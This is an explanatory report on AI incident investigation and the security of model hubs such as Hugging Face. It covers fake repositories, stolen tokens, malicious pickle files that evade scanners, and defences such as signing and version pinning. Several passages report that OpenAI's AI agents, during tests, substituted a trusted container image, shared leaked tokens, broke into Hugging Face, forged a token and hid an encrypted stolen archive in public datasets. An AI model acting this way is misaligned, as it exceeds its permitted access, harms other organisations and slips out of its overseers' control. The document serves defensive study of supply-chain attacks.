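Air crash investigators can recover wreckage, but after an AI incident the developer usually holds the model, the logs and the training records. An investigation board would therefore need the power to stop the developer from deleting them. However, investigators can rerun a model from the moment before it misbehaved, as Anthropic did, and change one condition at a time, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft.

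Investigators would also need to be independent of the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. The November recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies. They would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and require Cal OES to investigate after each order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That requirement would not have led to an investigation in July, because OpenAI stopped the tests itself and the state would have had no reason to order a shutdown.

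## Model hubs: how trust in shared models and data can fail

Anyone who downloads a model from a hub has to assume that the account that posted it is genuine, the file is the one its author published, the file is safe to open, and the hub's own systems are secure. Each of these assumptions proved wrong at least once in 2026. Hugging Face found no sign that the July intruders had tampered with public models, but their access might well have allowed it. Reports to Cal OES or the AI Office do not help users decide whether a model is safe to download.

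### Whether the account is genuine

In early May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main difference was an added instruction to run a script from the repository. On a Windows computer, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

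Those numbers don't reliably show how many people the malware reached. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns, and HiddenLayer considers the totals almost certainly inflated. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the attackers probably automated some of the downloads. The inflated figures still did harm, because many people assume that others have already checked a model with a high count.

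Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found nearly identical malware in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, so the operation had probably been running for about two weeks. PyPI took less than an hour to remove the malicious package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published, so a large registry can sometimes react much faster.

Someone else can also use a genuine account. OpenAI reports that the agent that found 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens in July confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then shared the tokens with other agents. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains that a write token lets its holder change any repository the token's owner can change, including those of organisations the owner belongs to. One researcher's leaked token could therefore let an attacker alter a company's model.

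Software can also expose tokens even when their owners make no mistake. The security company Aikido found that Hugging Face's official client program saved tokens in files that other users of the same computer could often read. Version 1.16.0 fixed this. The flaw hardly matters on a personal laptop, but it could matter on a university server with hundreds of users.

### Whether the file is the one its author published

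A model's name on a hub normally leads to its latest version, which anyone with write access can replace. Nearly all replacements are ordinary improvements. But if someone steals that access and uploads their own version, programs that fetch the model by name will also download it, usually without alerting anyone that the file has changed.

OpenAI's agents made a substitution of this kind inside the company's own network. The package server also stored copies of the container images that test machines start from. In an attack that began on 9 July, an agent exploited a flaw in the server to store an image the agents controlled under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. A machine that later requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version and run it.

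The agent was trying to make this happen to the machine it was supposed to break into, because controlling that machine would have completed its task. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any machine loaded the image. It says this attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

The substitution depended on machines requesting the image by name. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. A machine that requests an image by its hash and checks that the image it receives matches will reject a substitute, whatever its name.

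Many users run large models on ordinary computers by downloading a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space, instead of the author's file. Someone other than the model's maker usually produces this copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies, from 61 publishers. None included enough information about how the publisher made the copy for an outsider to reproduce it and check that the result was identical.

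The problem seems to be mostly poor record-keeping. When Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details for four of the repositories, they could recreate seven of eight files exactly. Volunteers who maintain Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have made more than 96% of its packages reproducible in tests, though this took about a decade.

Records of which model came from which are also incomplete. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing a model's ancestry, cites research showing that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. So if someone finds a hidden fault in a popular model, it may be hard to identify all the models that inherited it.

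### Whether opening the file is safe

Some model formats hold only numbers and labels. Others also contain instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and a malicious author can include instructions that do something else. The best-known such format is pickle, from the programming language Python. A pickle file can call almost any function available on the computer, so merely loading a model can run an attacker's program.

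*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Some of these repositories belonged to OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so the format alone does not make a model suspicious.

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models, including one from JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, but the results can be hard to act on. In the study by Qin and colleagues, 21 of the 8,859 files with a scan result were labelled "unsafe" and 2,998 were labelled "caution". Users who see warnings on a third of scanned files will probably learn to ignore them. In a separate test, PickleScan, another scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

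Scanners also miss malicious files. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built malicious test files and tried them on ten scanners and four model hubs. One type of file escaped detection 63% of the time. It also got past the restricted loader that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, applies by default. One basic reason scanners fail, according to *PickleBall* (2025), is that many of them work from a list of dangerous functions, and an attacker can look for one that is missing.

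The scanner that Qin and colleagues developed did much better, detecting all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagging only 0.7% of the harmless ones. But they also assembled the test set, and attackers can study any scanner once it is public. Publishers can remove this particular danger by switching to a format that contains no instructions.

Storing a model's weights in a safe format does not protect a user who runs other code from the repository. The fake Privacy Filter's malicious code was in its script, so the format of the weights made no difference. Some genuine models also need their own Python code to work, and Hugging Face's libraries have a setting that lets users refuse to run it.

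That setting has not always worked. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models, could run a repository's code even when the user refused permission. The library checked for permission only while downloading a model, so it missed code loaded in other ways. NixOS's *Diffusers* describes a related flaw in which files could change after the library checked them but before it loaded them.

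Version 0.38.0 fixed both problems. In late October, Hugging Face repaired the same protection again, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements. A user who never updates the library may therefore be relying on a refusal that does not work.

### Whether the hub's own systems are sound

A hub opens far more strangers' files than any of its users do, and a malicious file can take advantage of this.

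In July the agents did this in two main ways. Some data formats let a file point to data stored elsewhere instead of containing it, which is convenient for very large datasets. If the hub's machine follows the pointer without checking where it leads, it may read one of its own private files and display the contents as part of the dataset. The agents first obtained credentials from a Hugging Face worker this way.

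The second way used a template, which is text with placeholders that software fills in by evaluating small expressions. If the software evaluates any expression a stranger writes, the stranger may be able to run commands. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described both ways as running code, but OpenAI later reported that the first dataset had only read files.

Flaws like these are common in software that handles complicated files. They did so much damage at Hugging Face because the machines opening strangers' datasets also held credentials for the production system. The operator of an ordinary website can reduce the danger by accepting only a few simple file types, but a model hub exists to accept large, unusual files from strangers. Its operator should therefore expect that someone will eventually take over a machine that opens them.

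### What each defence can do

A user can choose a fixed version of a model, identified by a code that the hub derives from its contents. If an attacker adds a new version, the old one stays unchanged and the user's programs continue to fetch it. The user must still trust the hub to send the right file, unless they have recorded the file's hash from a good copy and check the download against it.

Fixing the version does not protect a user who chose a malicious model in the first place, and it covers only what is in the repository. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from another website, so the attackers could change what it did without altering any file on Hugging Face.

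A digital signature adds evidence of who published a file. The publisher's software calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. The user's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a successful check links the model to a known identity and confirms that nobody has altered it since signing. With one method, the publisher also records the signature in a public log, which makes a forgery easier to notice.

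The signature check proves a model's origin but not that it behaves well. A criminal can validly sign malware under their own identity, so the user has to know whose signature to expect. An honest publisher can also sign a model without realising that its training data has given it a hidden fault. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest maker of quantized copies can validly sign a tampered copy.

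Signatures are most useful when someone breaks into the hub. If publishers keep their keys elsewhere, an intruder with full control of the hub can replace a file but cannot sign the replacement as the publisher. That protection disappears if the hub signs whatever an account uploads, because anyone with a stolen token could then get a valid signature.

Hugging Face lets users restrict a token to particular repositories, which limits what a thief can do with it. It also recommends a separate token for each use, so that cancelling one does not disrupt the rest. Automated systems can avoid storing a token by proving their identity at the start of each run and receiving one that soon expires. Anyone who finds another person's token can cancel it, and Hugging Face emails the owner.

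Even a well-designed token is secure only if the hub protects the keys it uses to issue tokens. On 12 July, an agent used key material stolen from Hugging Face to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account. The user could not have prevented this by choosing narrower settings.

Processing uploads in isolation would have limited the July intrusion most directly. A hub can open each upload in a temporary environment that holds no lasting credentials and cannot reach other internal systems. Previews of private datasets need some access, but a token that works for one dataset and expires within minutes would be enough. Users can similarly open unfamiliar models on a machine that contains no passwords or valuable files.

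| Defence | Fake account | Stolen write token | Replaced file | File that runs code | Break-in at the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | No | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Yes, for the model file itself | No |
| Fixed version checked by hash | No | Yes, if fixed before the change | Yes, if fixed before the change | No | Yes, if the user already has the correct hash |
| Publisher's signature | Yes, if the user knows whose to expect | Yes, if the thief does not have the key | Yes | No | Yes, if the hub does not hold the key |
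| Narrow, short-lived token | No | Limits what the thief can change, and for how long | Only if the replacement needs a token | No | No, if the intruder can forge tokens |
| Isolated processing | No | No | No | Contains the damage | Makes one less likely |

A small team with time for only two of these precautions should probably start with safe formats and fixed versions, because it can adopt both without waiting for publishers or the hub to change anything.

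### A stolen token and a popular model

The most popular pickle model that Qin and colleagues found had 7.2 million downloads a month, or about 10,000 an hour. In a hypothetical attack, a thief uses a stolen token to alter an equally popular model, and the hub restores the original six hours later. By then, people and programs would have downloaded the altered model about 60,000 times.

| Share of downloads that request an earlier fixed version | Downloads of the original | Downloads of the altered file |
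|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60,000 |
| 30% | 18,000 | 42,000 |
| 90% | 54,000 | 6,000 |

There are fewer affected computers than downloads, because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. If each affected computer downloads it four times on average, the 42,000 downloads in the middle row reach 10,500 computers. Every computer that loads an altered pickle file without effective protection may run the thief's program. No program runs if the file is in a safe format, but the computers' owners may still be using a model whose answers someone has changed.

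Faster detection would also help. If the hub noticed the change after one hour instead of six, and 30% of downloads still used fixed versions, 7,000 downloads would contain the altered file. With detection after six hours, about 88% of downloads would have to use fixed versions to keep the number that low. A hub can improve its own monitoring more easily than it can change the habits of thousands of customers.

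Restoring the original does not remove the altered copies already on people's computers. Pinning, which means setting software to always download one exact version, can prolong the problem. If 50 teams start using the model during the six hours and pin the altered version, and each downloads it 20 times a day for ten days, they will download it another 10,000 times. The hub therefore needs to block the altered version and contact everyone who downloaded it, which is difficult if they were not logged in.

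### How widely people use these defences

Safe formats are the most widely adopted protection. In Qin and colleagues' sample, more than 90% of popular new repositories contained no pickle files. The rest matter because some are very popular and moving everyone off pickle is awkward. A restricted loader can protect users in the meantime, but one refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

It is much less clear how many users fix versions, because libraries normally fetch the latest one unless told otherwise. Releasebot lists an October change in which the Diffusers developers fixed the versions of the outside tools in their automated build system. In the same month, another Hugging Face library began passing a user's chosen version of a model's code to every part of the software that loads it, which suggests that some parts previously did not use that version.

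Model signing is new. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of a common tool that works with models of any size and format. By July, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle platform had adopted the standard, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue.

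Signing probably has to be automatic to become common. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that users had correctly signed only 9.65% of the 399,520 code changes they pushed themselves. The share was 33% among all changes in the sample, including those that GitHub signs automatically. Software developers have had signing tools for years, so there is little reason to expect people who publish models to be more diligent.

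Hugging Face has improved its token design more slowly than it intended. After a breach in 2024, the company made narrow tokens the default and said it planned to retire the broader read and write tokens, according to TechTarget. Its documentation still lists the broader tokens. On 8 June 2026, about a month before the intrusion, the company introduced publishing without a stored token, according to its *Changelog*. A few days later it gave large organisations automated accounts that work only with narrow tokens.

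In October it added passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or security key instead of a password. Passkeys make it harder to steal an account by tricking its owner, but they don't protect a token that someone has pasted into a public dataset.

Less public evidence exists about isolated processing, because only the hub can see how its machines work. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. An independent audit could show users whether machines that open uploads still hold valuable credentials.

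### One hub and its dependents

Hugging Face is so widely used that a single failure can spread far. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025) reports that 200,000 libraries depend on its main client library. A company may rely on the hub without having chosen to, because one of its tools downloads a model in the background. A flaw in the client, like the one that left tokens readable, can affect all of these libraries until they update.

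Concentrating models on one hub also has advantages. When Hugging Face cancels a leaked token, the token stops working everywhere on the platform. Security companies can watch one site instead of hundreds, which is how HiddenLayer got copies of files that OpenAI's agents had stolen. If the same models were spread over 50 small hubs, an intruder would reach fewer users at a time, but many of those hubs could not afford a security team.

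It makes sense for most organisations to keep using the hub but depend on it less from day to day. A hospital that has tested a model can store a copy with its hash on its own servers and update it only after checking the new version. The hospital would then be unaffected if someone replaced the model on the hub for six hours, and it could keep working if the hub went offline. It would also have to watch for security fixes, since an outdated copy gradually becomes a risk.

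Nearly all downloads go to about 45,000 of the millions of model repositories, so a hub could require stronger security for those without burdening the rest.

OpenAI's agents also used the hub's free storage and Spaces to relay traffic, commands and results. They encrypted a private benchmark archive and uploaded it to a public dataset in five pieces. Malware scanners are of little help here because they cannot recognise anything in an encrypted archive, so a hub has to check how accounts behave as well as what they upload.

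### Openness and tighter access

Hugging Face could reduce some of these risks by checking the identity of everyone who publishes, or by reviewing uploads before they appear. Identity checks might have stopped the fake OpenAI repository, or at least made it harder to create. They would have done much less against OpenAI's agents, which used the tokens of real users who would have passed any check.

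Reviewing every upload would be slow and often fail. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a student could identify malware in a proposed code change by examining it and running it in isolation. Nobody can examine a model's billions of weights in the same way, and a model with a hidden fault may behave normally in every test a reviewer thinks of. New repositories also arrive too quickly for people to check, so reviewers would have to rely mostly on automatic tools like the scanners that already miss attacks.

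Another proposal is to limit who can download powerful open-weight models, since criminals can run them without safeguards. That danger is real, but the July incident gives little support to restricting downloads. The agents were running on OpenAI's closed models, and Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate them. An attack by criminals using an open model would strengthen the case for restrictions.

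Openness also helps people find problems. HiddenLayer could examine the fake Privacy Filter because anyone could download it, and researchers can measure how well scanners perform because the models are public. But openness also let the agents leave stolen files where strangers could collect them. A hub could reduce that harm by delaying public access to large encrypted files from new accounts, though the delay would inconvenience some honest researchers.

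There is a better case for tighter rules on what happens after publication. A hub can let anyone publish but keep new accounts off its trending list until someone has checked them, which would have denied the fake repository much of its audience. It can also refuse to run code from a repository by default. For the most downloaded models, it could require a second person to approve each new version, so that one leaked token would not be enough to change a file on thousands of computers.
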